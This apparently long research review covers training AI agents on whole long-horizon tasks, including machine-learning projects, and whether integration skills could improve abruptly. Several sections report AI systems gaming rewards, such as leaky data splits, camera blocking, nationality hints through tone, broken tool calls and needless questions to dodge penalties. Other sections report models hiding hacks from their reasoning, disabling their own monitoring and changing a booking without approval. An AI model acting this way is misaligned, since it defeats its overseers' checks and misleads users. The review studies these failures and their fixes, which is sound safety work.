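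Finally, an agent may do better because its training resembles the test. Wang and colleagues built separate training data for each type of test they used. Yang and colleagues kept T1's training tasks separate from Terminal-Bench, but trained and tested the agent in the same harness. The choice of harness can affect scores more than training does. GPT-5.4 scored 54.8% in T1's harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's own, a larger difference than T1's gain from reinforcement learning.

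T1 resolved 64.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 51.5% in T1's harness. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, however, T1 scored 27.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 37.3. This reversal would be surprising if T1's lead on the first test came mainly from a general ability to complete long tasks.

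## Training on whole machine-learning research tasks

The running example is a small machine-learning project, and full-sized ones are among the tasks that take the most time and computing power for an agent to practice on. In MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions, the agent inspects a dataset, trains models on it and submits predictions for hidden test data. Developers who use MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions, commonly allow 12 hours for each. Much of that time goes to running the agent's programs, because each one may have to train a model.

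Reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 25,600 in one training run. If each had been a 12-hour project, with 64 running at once, the training would have taken 200 days. Developers have therefore mostly trained agents on something shorter than a whole project, and what they cut determines which connections between stages the agent practices.

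Another difficulty is that an agent can score well despite making an unsound comparison. For example, it may carefully tune one model, leave the other untuned and declare the first one better, yet still produce excellent predictions.

### One program per attempt

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, reduced the project to writing a single program. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B, read a competition description and wrote a complete solution in one response of at most 1,024 tokens. Half the time, it tried to improve an earlier program. The reward was the program's score on the competition's test data.

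In this kind of training, many programs run at once and the first to finish supply the next update. Over a given period, a program that takes one minute supplies ten times as many samples as an equally likely one that takes ten minutes. If the quick program has an advantage of +0.1 and the slow one +0.3, the quick one still gets over three times the total push (10 × 0.1 against 1 × 0.3). On one competition, the model settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored higher. The duration-aware gradient corrects this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, Δt:

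∇J = E[ Σ_k Δt_k × A_k × ∇ log π(a_k | s_k) ]

The quick program's total push is then 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1, and the slow one's is 1 × 10 × 0.3 = 3.

Yang and colleagues also gave partial credit. A program that failed completely scored −10, and each milestone reached, such as loading the data or training a model, added 0.1. A frozen copy of the language model inserted print statements to mark the milestones, since the copy being trained could have learned to print them without doing the work. The credit depends only on how far the program got, so a program that evaluates on the wrong rows still receives all of it.

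The best of 128 programs from the trained model beat much larger 2024 models, which had no such training, on 8 of 12 competitions. But Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each competition and tested it on that same competition with the same grader. Each copy could learn which methods suit one dataset without learning how to run a project. It also wrote each solution in one piece, so it never had to find a file it had saved an hour earlier. Yang and colleagues leave training one model on many tasks, and solving a task one component at a time, to future work.

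Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, treat time as a cost instead of correcting for it. They replace the score r with:

r − ρ × δ

Here δ is the program's running time, and ρ is the score the agent can earn per second, estimated from past attempts. Suppose one program scores 0.80 in 100 seconds and another scores 0.84 in 300 seconds. If the first is the best use of time available, ρ is 0.008, so subtracting ρδ leaves 0 for the first and −1.56 for the second. A program that crashed immediately would receive almost no penalty under this rule, so Tian and Yang treat every failure as having run for the full time limit and give it a score of −10.

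With Qwen3.5-4B, the method scored 19.2% higher on average than ordinary reinforcement learning within the same time budget, excluding the best and worst of the 22 competitions. On a task that involved training a small language model quickly, it increased the margin below the target error by 85.7%, but the agent only proposed changes in this task, and a stronger model implemented them.

An agent trained this way has a reason to skip checks. In the example with two programs, spending 10 seconds to compare the evaluated rows with a saved test file would lower the reward by 0.08, twice the difference between the two scores. The check would raise the reward only if it led to a better submission.

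### Single steps from a longer project

Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 134 competitions for 400 updates. In each rollout, the model took only one step of a project: it wrote a first program, repaired one that had crashed, or improved one that worked. The program then ran, the model received its reward, and the rollout ended. Cai and colleagues call reinforcement learning on full attempts computationally intractable.

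The starting points came from the model's own work. Each new program joined a growing pool, along with its output and score, and later rollouts could start from it. The method favors starting points with a high value of:

standard deviation of the group's rewards × (1 − average reward)

This is zero when all eight attempts earn the same reward, and low when the model already does well.

| Training | Competitions with a medal |
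|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Imitation of successful steps | 36.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 34.9% |
| AceGRPO without the growing pool | 45.5% |
| AceGRPO without selective sampling | 42.7% |
| AceGRPO | 51.5% |

A submission counts as winning a medal if it would have won one on the original leaderboard. Each model had 66 runs, three on each of 22 competitions. The untrained model won medals in 18 runs and the trained model in 34. Counting only the first valid submission in each run, the reported percentages correspond to 6 and 18 medals. So about three-quarters of the trained model's advantage (12 of 16 medals) was present when the agent first had a working program, and the rest came from later improvements.

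Training on single steps can evidently improve performance on a 12-hour project. None of the alternatives in the table involved training on whole projects, so the experiment can't show whether that would work better than training on single steps.

In these rollouts, later steps start from the agent's real output, so the model practices working with its own flawed programs. But it isn't rewarded for preparing for later steps, because the reward for each step depends only on the program's score and its improvement over the previous one. For example, a first program gets no extra reward for saving its validation rows for later use.

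*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a similar approach on a larger scale, with 5,758 tasks. It trains separate operations "rather than training full trajectories", and adds a fourth operation that combines two programs. A search program chooses the next operation, records each attempt and gives the model the relevant parts of the record. With the same search program, training raised the medal rate of a 35-billion-parameter model from 39.4% to 60.6%. An enhanced search program raised it to 71.2%. The harness provides much of the continuity in this system, so the model may not need to learn it.

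### KLong and the 12-hour task

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to training on the whole task. Their 106-billion-parameter agent reads a research paper and writes code to reproduce it, without access to the original code. Its main test is PaperBench, in which a judge model grades reproductions of 20 papers against detailed rubrics. Liu and colleagues call end-to-end reinforcement learning infeasible for such tasks because one can take more than 12 hours.

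Liu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate thousands of transcripts produced by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The transcripts were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and started each piece with the instructions and the part where the agent reads the paper. This kept the original goal in context in every piece. But if the agent created a file early and needed it hundreds of turns later, the two events could easily fall in different pieces. The model would then train on the use of the file without the decision to create it in context.

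Reinforcement learning followed, with time limits of two, four and then six hours. Each attempt started at the beginning of the task and stopped when time ran out. A judge then graded the code. Training split the attempt into overlapping pieces, as before, and weighted each piece by its score minus the average score of all pieces from attempts at that task.

| Training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
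| Basic imitation | 38.6 |
| Plus long transcripts in pieces | 55.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitating long transcripts produced 17.3 of the 24 points gained. It also raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733 and the average running time from 1.5 to 8.9 hours, so much of this gain may come from working longer. The final model scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking (51.3), which is about ten times as large, but lower than its teacher, Claude 4.5 Sonnet (69.8).

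The reinforcement learning is close to end-to-end, since the agent starts each task from the beginning and learns from a grade for the result. But the six-hour limit is well below the average running time after imitation, so it would have cut off many attempts. Agents spend the early part of a task reading and coding and the later part mostly running experiments. The limit therefore removes practice at the stage where an agent has to reconcile its results with its earlier choices.

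It is also unclear how much the growing time limit contributed. If the three stages ran in sequence, as described in the method, the six-hour version had also trained the longest. The ablation doesn't include an agent that trained for the same number of updates under a fixed limit.

The gains from reinforcement learning on other kinds of tasks were small:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
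|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 304 of 500 | 314 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, terminal tasks | 7 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| SEC-bench, security tasks | 15 of 300 | 23 of 300 |
| MLE-bench Lite, medals | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Any one of these differences could easily be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction, which is weak evidence that the agent learned something general.

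### Imitating long improvement runs

*AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the whole project in the training data but used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. A teacher agent worked on machine-learning and programming tasks for hours, submitting a solution, reading its score and revising it over many rounds. The researchers kept transcripts in which the final score was high and the agent had followed the rules. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the decisions that moved the solution forward. Failed experiments stayed in the transcript as context, so the model could learn how to recover from failures without learning to repeat them. But as with rejection fine-tuning, the model may still copy an unsound comparison from a transcript that ended in a good submission.

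AREX-2 won medals in 81.8% of MLE-bench Lite competitions with short documents of advice in its context. The untrained model won medals in 28.8% without this advice, and in 68.2% with the same advice and the same number of rounds as AREX-2. Training therefore accounts for 13.6 points, or about three of the 22 competitions.

| System | What the model trained on | Medal rate before | Medal rate after | Share of missing medals gained |
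|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGRPO | Single steps, by reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 51.5% | 33% |
| Frontis-MA1 | Single steps, by imitation and reinforcement learning | 39.4% | 60.6% | 35% |
| AREX-2 | Whole projects, by imitation | 68.2% | 81.8% | 43% |

The last column shows each gain divided by the distance from the starting rate to 100%. The three results are similar, which gives little reason to think that training on whole projects is necessary for a good competition score. The systems also differ in base models, harnesses and training data. A better test would be to cut AREX-2's transcripts into single rounds and train another copy of the model on those.

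The transfer to web research is more relevant to integration. AREX-2 scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, although none of the new transcripts involved web research. An earlier 122-billion-parameter model, trained on the same web research data without the new transcripts, scored 82.5%. At about 140 turns per question, AREX-2 was more than 12 points ahead. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a general skill of revising work over many rounds. But the two systems started from different base models, so some of the difference may have existed before training. Training Qwen3.8-27B only on the older data would separate these explanations.

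### What a competition score measures

A Kaggle medal depends on how well the submitted predictions match hidden test answers, so an agent can't win one by reporting an inflated score. If it accidentally validates on its training rows, it may choose a worse model and miss the medal. Competition training therefore gives the agent some incentive to keep its validation data separate, but it rewards following the announced plan, comparing methods fairly and describing experiments correctly only when doing so improves the predictions.

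The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) comes closer to research but deliberately leaves out much of the integration. Models choose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the programs. *TasteVal* measures how much computing time each model needs to match the best human expert on each of eight tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is strong evidence of skill at choosing experiments, but it provides less evidence that a model can keep its own code, data and results consistent, because the coding agent did much of that work.

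Jaffe and Sherburn also let one model, Opus 4.8, do both jobs. Its efficiency relative to the experts was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it directed a separate copy of itself as the coder, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. Dividing the work did not clearly hurt performance, but the experiment compared two harnesses and did not test how to train the model.

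Even strong models made comparisons that a careful researcher would avoid. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored single-run improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In another test, the researchers withheld the validation data and the scoring method, so models had to build their own evaluation sets. Opus 4.5 mostly took these sets from the training data it was given, and scores on them were often poor predictors of the real score. Both models tested were roughly half as efficient under these conditions, but the test had only four tasks and the drop was not statistically significant.

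### Checking the report against the work

Other recent tests directly check whether a report agrees with the experiments behind it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives an agent a recent scientific paper and has it write a follow-up. The benchmark has 15 open problems from ten scientists, who also verified the grading criteria. None of the agents met the scientists' standard.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) report that only 21 of 135 submissions passed a judge model's initial integrity check. They traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in those files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The agents had usually done some relevant work but then matched results to the wrong claims. A competition score wouldn't detect this failure of artifact consistency.

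Checking only whether a reported number appears in the files misses most of these errors. In the labeled sample, this check accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the claim's context with the result's. Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be correctly traceable.

Rerunning the code isn't sufficient either. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Text* that a program can reproduce the reported numbers without following the method in the report. In the running example, rerunning the evaluation script with the same seed would give the same wrong accuracy. Their system, ReAgent, therefore runs the code and also compares it with the report. Only 96 of the 188 agent-written projects they considered had enough material to audit, mostly because the others lacked datasets or trained models.

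None of the training methods in this section rewarded agreement between a report and its experiments. The new checkers could supply such a reward, but using them directly would be risky. The checker by Alfaqeeh and colleagues certifies only about 23 of every 100 numbers, and annotators judged 57–72% of the uncertified ones to be traceable. A penalty on every uncertified number would therefore fall on roughly 44 to 55 correct numbers per 100 and 22 to 33 incorrect ones. An agent could also avoid the penalty by reporting fewer numbers. Rewarding a judge model's verdict is also a problem because judges can disagree. On a sample of 30 submissions, a second judge passed twice as many as the first.

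## Which goal the agent learns to keep

An agent can keep one goal from the first stage of a task to the last without it being the user's goal. A reward for the finished result could strengthen any of three habits:

- keeping the user's goal, which in the running example is an honest estimate of how well the model works
- keeping the scorer's goal, which might be only a high accuracy figure in the report
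- persisting, or working on and rarely giving up, whatever the goal is

These habits are hard to tell apart when the checker is accurate and the agent can finish the task properly, but their differences show when the checker is weak or the agent should stop.

Suppose the model in the running example is 95% accurate on rows it trained on and 80% accurate on new ones. An attempt that uses the saved test file reports 80%. An attempt that splits the data again tests on 1,600 rows the model trained on and 400 new ones, so it reports 92%. Suppose two of eight attempts do this and the reward depends only on reported accuracy. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it weights the attempts as if those two had succeeded and the other six had failed.

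Persistence raises the score under many kinds of checker, so a higher score after training is weak evidence about whose goal the agent is pursuing. Suppose the user asks the agent to stop and report if any patient appears in both files. If one does, an agent that follows the instruction would stop at stage 1 and have no accuracy to report, but a persistent agent might finish the project anyway.

### Strategies that take several steps

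The second data split is a single action, and a reviewer who saw it would object. Some strategies are harder to spot because no single step looks wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe this problem in *MONA*, a paper on a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

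In the patient data example, the agent splits the data by row at stage 1, so records from the same patient end up in both the training and test files. At stage 3, it uses the saved test file and reports a high accuracy that is inflated by this overlap. The evaluated rows match the saved file, so a check comparing them passes. But whole-task training credits the row-wise split for the higher score, by the same mechanism that credits saving a useful file.

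Farquhar and colleagues expect this to get worse as tasks get longer, because there are more combinations of actions to find, early actions can undermine later evaluations, and the agent can reach states that its overseers don't understand. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward, which works only if they notice the hacking.

MONA limits what training can optimize. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA favors the action that maximizes:

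r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for action a in situation s. The approval, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. An overseer who hasn't noticed the repeated patients would probably approve equally of both ways of splitting the data. Training would then give the agent no incentive to prefer the leaky split.

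Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

| Environment | Intended behavior | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | Write programs that do better on separate, high-quality tests |
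| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hint at the nationality in the rewritten text | Decide without using nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. The third was a small grid world with longer sequences of moves. Both methods received the same rewards but differed in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

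The researchers designed the loan environment so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training learned to convey it through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned of "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality label, this agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score stayed about the same.

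The experiments are deliberately simple, and two details limit what they show about approval. In the programming environment, the researchers prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In one loan experiment, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed. The model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so the approval signal probably had little effect there. The evidence from tasks with more than two steps comes from the grid world, where training with a longer horizon made the agent more likely to block the camera.

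### What MONA gives up

MONA also removes the later credit that can teach an agent to save the test file. The agent then gets credit for saving the file only if the overseer predicts that it will be useful. If the overseer can predict that, component training could teach the same habit.

Both the main advantage of whole-task training and the risk that MONA addresses therefore come from crediting early actions for later effects that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues suggest an intermediate version in which rewards credit only actions taken within a limited number of earlier steps. In the running example, a limit long enough to credit the saved file at stage 3 is also long enough to credit the leaky split.

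The MONA paper acknowledges that its method reduces performance. Its example is AlphaGo's Move 37, a winning move in Go that looked like a mistake to experts and that an overseer would probably not have approved. The paper does not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advises better monitoring first.

The approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the step. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the agent again learned to hint at nationality. Critics and restored-state comparisons therefore don't offer MONA's protection, because they assign credit to each step from later results. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step, such as writing a program that returns the expected test answers, or the second data split in the running example.

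*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackages the grid world and replaces the overseer's perfect approval with classifiers that learn to predict intended and hacked behavior. In the original results, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behavior in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. Heath's best run with a learned overseer had no observed hacking, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to do either. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe after full training.

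### The grader's preference and the user's

A model that pursues the user's goal and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's described the reverse.

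Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in 14 coding evaluations that tested harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities and no grader was involved, the model's behavior changed comparatively little over training.

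This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the scorer's goal in particular. It isn't evidence about the effect of training on long tasks, because the experiment compared checkpoints with different amounts of training and did not vary the length of the training tasks.

### What developers observed during training

Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a system that turns these reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores:

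- Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking needless clarifying questions. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

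In both cases, the scorer's goal favored doing less work, so pursuing it is clearly different from persistence. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes hacks easier to catch, because users complain when they don't get what they want. That is plausible for an unhelpful question, but a user would be less likely to notice an accuracy figure that is 12 points too high.

In October 2026, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google also analyzed a small, separate run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while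 words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures all describe the same hacks, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

OpenAI described agents that inferred too much permission from routine instructions, and suggested over-persistence as one possible cause, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

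### Whether better checks would help

These problems may come more from the checkers than from whole-task training. If the checker in the running example compared the evaluated rows with the saved file, the second split would no longer earn a reward, and training would favor using the saved file. The same long-range credit would then strengthen consistency with the user's goal.

Microsoft has tested a version of this idea. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes ThinkingBox, a simulated business environment in which an agent talks to a simulated user and works with stored records. The paper scores the agent on the final records, the side effects and the conversation, and uses the same checks as a training reward.

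In *ThinkingBox*, Kundu and Milletari (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on a traveler's request to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy required a manager to approve first. The model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20. A checker that rewarded only customer satisfaction would have favored the original behavior.

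The model passed 107 of the benchmark's 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38 before training. This is a demanding measure, since an agent needs a success rate of almost 97% per attempt to have an even chance of passing 20 in a row. The improvement suggests that the agent learned more than how to refuse requests. But the experiment doesn't include a copy trained with a weaker checker, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the quality of the checks. *Steering RL Training* uses a small model and a deliberate loophole in how its code is tested, a setup that would suit such a comparison.

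Checks on intermediate artifacts have a mixed record. In *MONA*, ordinary training included a check in each of the two language-model environments. One required the tests to be correct, and the other required the rewritten application not to mention nationality. The agents passed these checks and still prepared a hack for the next step. A mechanical comparison of row numbers would be much harder to cheat, but it covers only the failure the developer thought of.

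A developer could also reward the agent for reporting its own deviations. Suppose an honest evaluation earns 0.80, a leaked one earns 0.92 if undetected and 0 if detected, and a leaked one that the agent reports earns 0.70. If the checker detects 30% of leaks, hiding one earns 0.64 on average, so reporting is better than hiding, and honest work is better than both. If the checker detects only 10%, hiding earns 0.83 on average and becomes the best choice. A reward for reporting therefore needs a fairly good independent check. If the reward for reporting exceeded the reward for honest work, it would encourage the agent to cause problems in order to report them.

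None of the training experiments described here tested a reward for reporting deviations. Google's small run indirectly supports caution, since penalizing what the model wrote about its shortcuts mainly made it write less about them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long rollouts, and that training this ability directly kept the model aligned for longer. This supports the view that better goal consistency can make an agent more faithful to the user. But OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say whether the training used whole tasks or separate exercises.

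Even a perfect checker might not determine which of the first two habits the agent learns. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader earns the same reward as one that cares about the user's goal, so training does not penalize it. The difference would appear only after training, when the model works with a weaker checker or none. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators also have to consider loopholes, because models may have had chances to learn reward-hacking strategies in training.

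### Longer tasks could help or hurt

Longer training tasks could make hacking more common by giving the agent more steps to combine and more chances to lose track of an instruction. OpenAI makes the related point that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions when it is used after training.

Length can also make a hack harder to learn. If an agent takes each of two necessary steps 5% of the time, independently, it takes both in one attempt out of 400. But an agent may not have to find the whole strategy at once. In the loan environment, the agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, then found a better one that needed more.

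Jackson and colleagues expect users to give less frequent but clearer feedback on longer tasks, because they will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback would help with visible failures, such as a program that doesn't run, but probably not with the leaked test set, which makes the outcome look better.

The studies described here don't settle the question, because none of them trained language-model agents on tasks of different lengths with the same checker. An experimenter could train copies of one model on short and long versions of the running example, with the same flawed checker and the same number of attempts, then count leaked evaluations on new projects. Some of these projects should require the agent to stop and report a problem, to distinguish persistence from faithfulness. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method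 for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This method could help determine whether any difference came from task length or from how often the checker rewarded a leak.

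## Whether integration could improve abruptly

The argument for an abrupt gain is that developers have trained models heavily on components, such as writing functions and fixing bugs, and much less on carrying one project through all its stages. If agents fail at long tasks mainly because they lack that practice, supplying it might bring a large improvement quickly. The improvement could be abrupt in any of three senses:

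- **Within a training run:** success on whole tasks stays near zero for many updates, then rises steeply.
- **Between model generations:** a new model finishes far more long tasks than the trend of earlier models predicts.
- **In use:** agents become able to finish a kind of work that users couldn't delegate a few months earlier.

One can happen without the others. For example, steady progress between models can still bring a fairly sudden change for users.

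### How steady progress can look like a jump

If an agent gets each of n dependent steps right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p^n. Over 20 steps, reliability of 90% per step gives about 12% success, 95% gives 36% and 99% gives 82%. Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 99% therefore raises the task success rate by about 70 points.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to other researchers' reports that large models suddenly acquired abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as multi-digit calculation. The usual score gave credit only when every digit was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They concluded that many reported jumps came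 from the choice of metric.

But going from 90% to 99% success per step means removing nine out of ten errors, which is a lot of progress. The next table shows what happens if the error rate per step halves with each model generation.

| Errors per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0% |
| 5% | 36% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.63% | 88% | 53% |
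| 0.31% | 94% | 73% |

Halving the error rate never raises the success rate by more than about 25 points. Success on the longer task rises later, but no more steeply. An all-or-nothing metric can therefore turn steady progress into a rise over several generations. It can't explain a jump from 12% to 82% in one generation, because that would require the error rate to fall tenfold at once.

A jump in finished tasks can matter to users even when the steps improve smoothly. Suppose a project would take a user 10 hours, and checking the agent's version takes 4 hours whether or not it is right. At 36% success, delegating adds an average of 0.4 hours per project. At 82%, it saves 4.2 hours. Delegating starts to save time once success passes 40%.

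### Why training can stall and then speed up

Training can also cause a plateau, because GRPO with an outcome reward needs at least one success in a group of attempts to learn from it. The chance that a group of eight includes at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^8, where p is now the success rate of a single attempt at the whole task.

| Success rate of one attempt | Chance of any success in eight |
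|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |

An update on 100 tasks would contain about one useful group at the lowest success rate and 57 at the highest. Each success makes later successes more likely, so learning accelerates.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a single parameter z sets the success rate p = 1/(1 + e^−z), as in the example of saving the test file. The gradient of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small. With steps of size 1 and no noise, going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 905 steps, going from 1% to 10% takes 95, and going from 10% to 90% takes 27, so almost nine-tenths of the steps happen before the success rate reaches 1%.

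Whether a run leaves the plateau can depend on a handful of early successes. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations: rotating a string of five digits and adding 3 to its first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. After identical reinforcement learning, two models still scored zero, while Gemma-3-1B averaged 47.6%. According to the logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 20,000 attempts.

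A little practice on mixed problems made the outcome depend much less on luck. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%. With 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised the score from 75.1% to 98.8%. Two models can therefore score the same on the parts and zero on the whole, yet respond very differently to the same training, so a forecaster could not have predicted from those scores alone which model would improve.

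Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, created the examples from skills the model already had. Their main test used the string functions from Yuan and colleagues' experiments. A small model, trained on chains of one and two functions, applied each function in a longer chain separately, and a program passed each result to the next function. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 512 of the assembled solutions, about an eighth of which were wrong, and continued with reinforcement learning. These are the results for chains of four:

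| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None on longer chains | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Below 3% |
| Warm start on assembled solutions | 38.7% |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning | 50.1% |

Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% even with twice as many tokens. With the warm start, the brief fine-tuning produced most of the gain, and reinforcement learning then added the rest more gradually.

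In another test, reinforcement learning alone was enough to train the model to write Python programs that combined three functions. The model reached 54.3% this way, compared with 55.6% when it had a warm start and half the token budget. It had started at 3.3%, so about a quarter of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The warm start was therefore essential only when the model almost never succeeded without it.

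### Whether integration lags for lack of practice

Suppose a task has four stages that each succeed 99% of the time and three connections between them that each hold 50% of the time. An agent would complete about 12% of such tasks. Perfecting every stage would raise this to only 12.5%, but making each connection hold 95% of the time would raise it to 82%. If agents were in this position, training on connections could raise the completion rate abruptly, even if the stages themselves didn't improve.

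Shin and colleagues' models could do single steps well but could rarely combine them. The untrained model solved 85.4% of four-function chains when a program gave it one function at a time, but only 0.2% of the same chains when it had to handle the whole chain itself. In a test with text-processing commands, a model wrote 118 of 119 single commands correctly but only 0.6% of six-command programs. One round of training on two-command programs raised its success on six-command programs to about 61%.

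That gain was abrupt, but the original failure was crude. Before the training, the model had answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command. Agents that already work for hundreds of turns don't have this fault, so there is no equally easy correction for them.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, measured how much practice a model needs to combine two skills. Using invented biographies, they taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recall facts from its training and to find facts in a text it was given. The combined task required both. For example, a text names a newspaper's new chief editor, and the model has to recall who the editor's business partner is and what that partner does.

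After learning the two skills separately, the model answered 35% of combined questions of a familiar form. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions, 7% of the full set of 180,919, then brought its average accuracy to about the level that fine-tuning reached with the full set. Models that had learned only one of the two skills gained much less from the same reinforcement learning.

The saving is smaller when the data for the separate skills, about 90,700 examples, are included. The whole program then used a little over half as much data as direct fine-tuning. The separate exercises also required the model to follow chains of two to five facts, so it didn't have to learn chaining from scratch, though it still had to learn to switch between memory and text within a chain.

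Before reinforcement learning, the model's first mistake typically came 18.5% of the way through the chain, usually while reading the text. Afterward, it came 71.8% of the way through, usually while recalling a fact. Once the model had learned to combine the skills, its weaker skill became the main limit, so further practice at combining them would have helped less.

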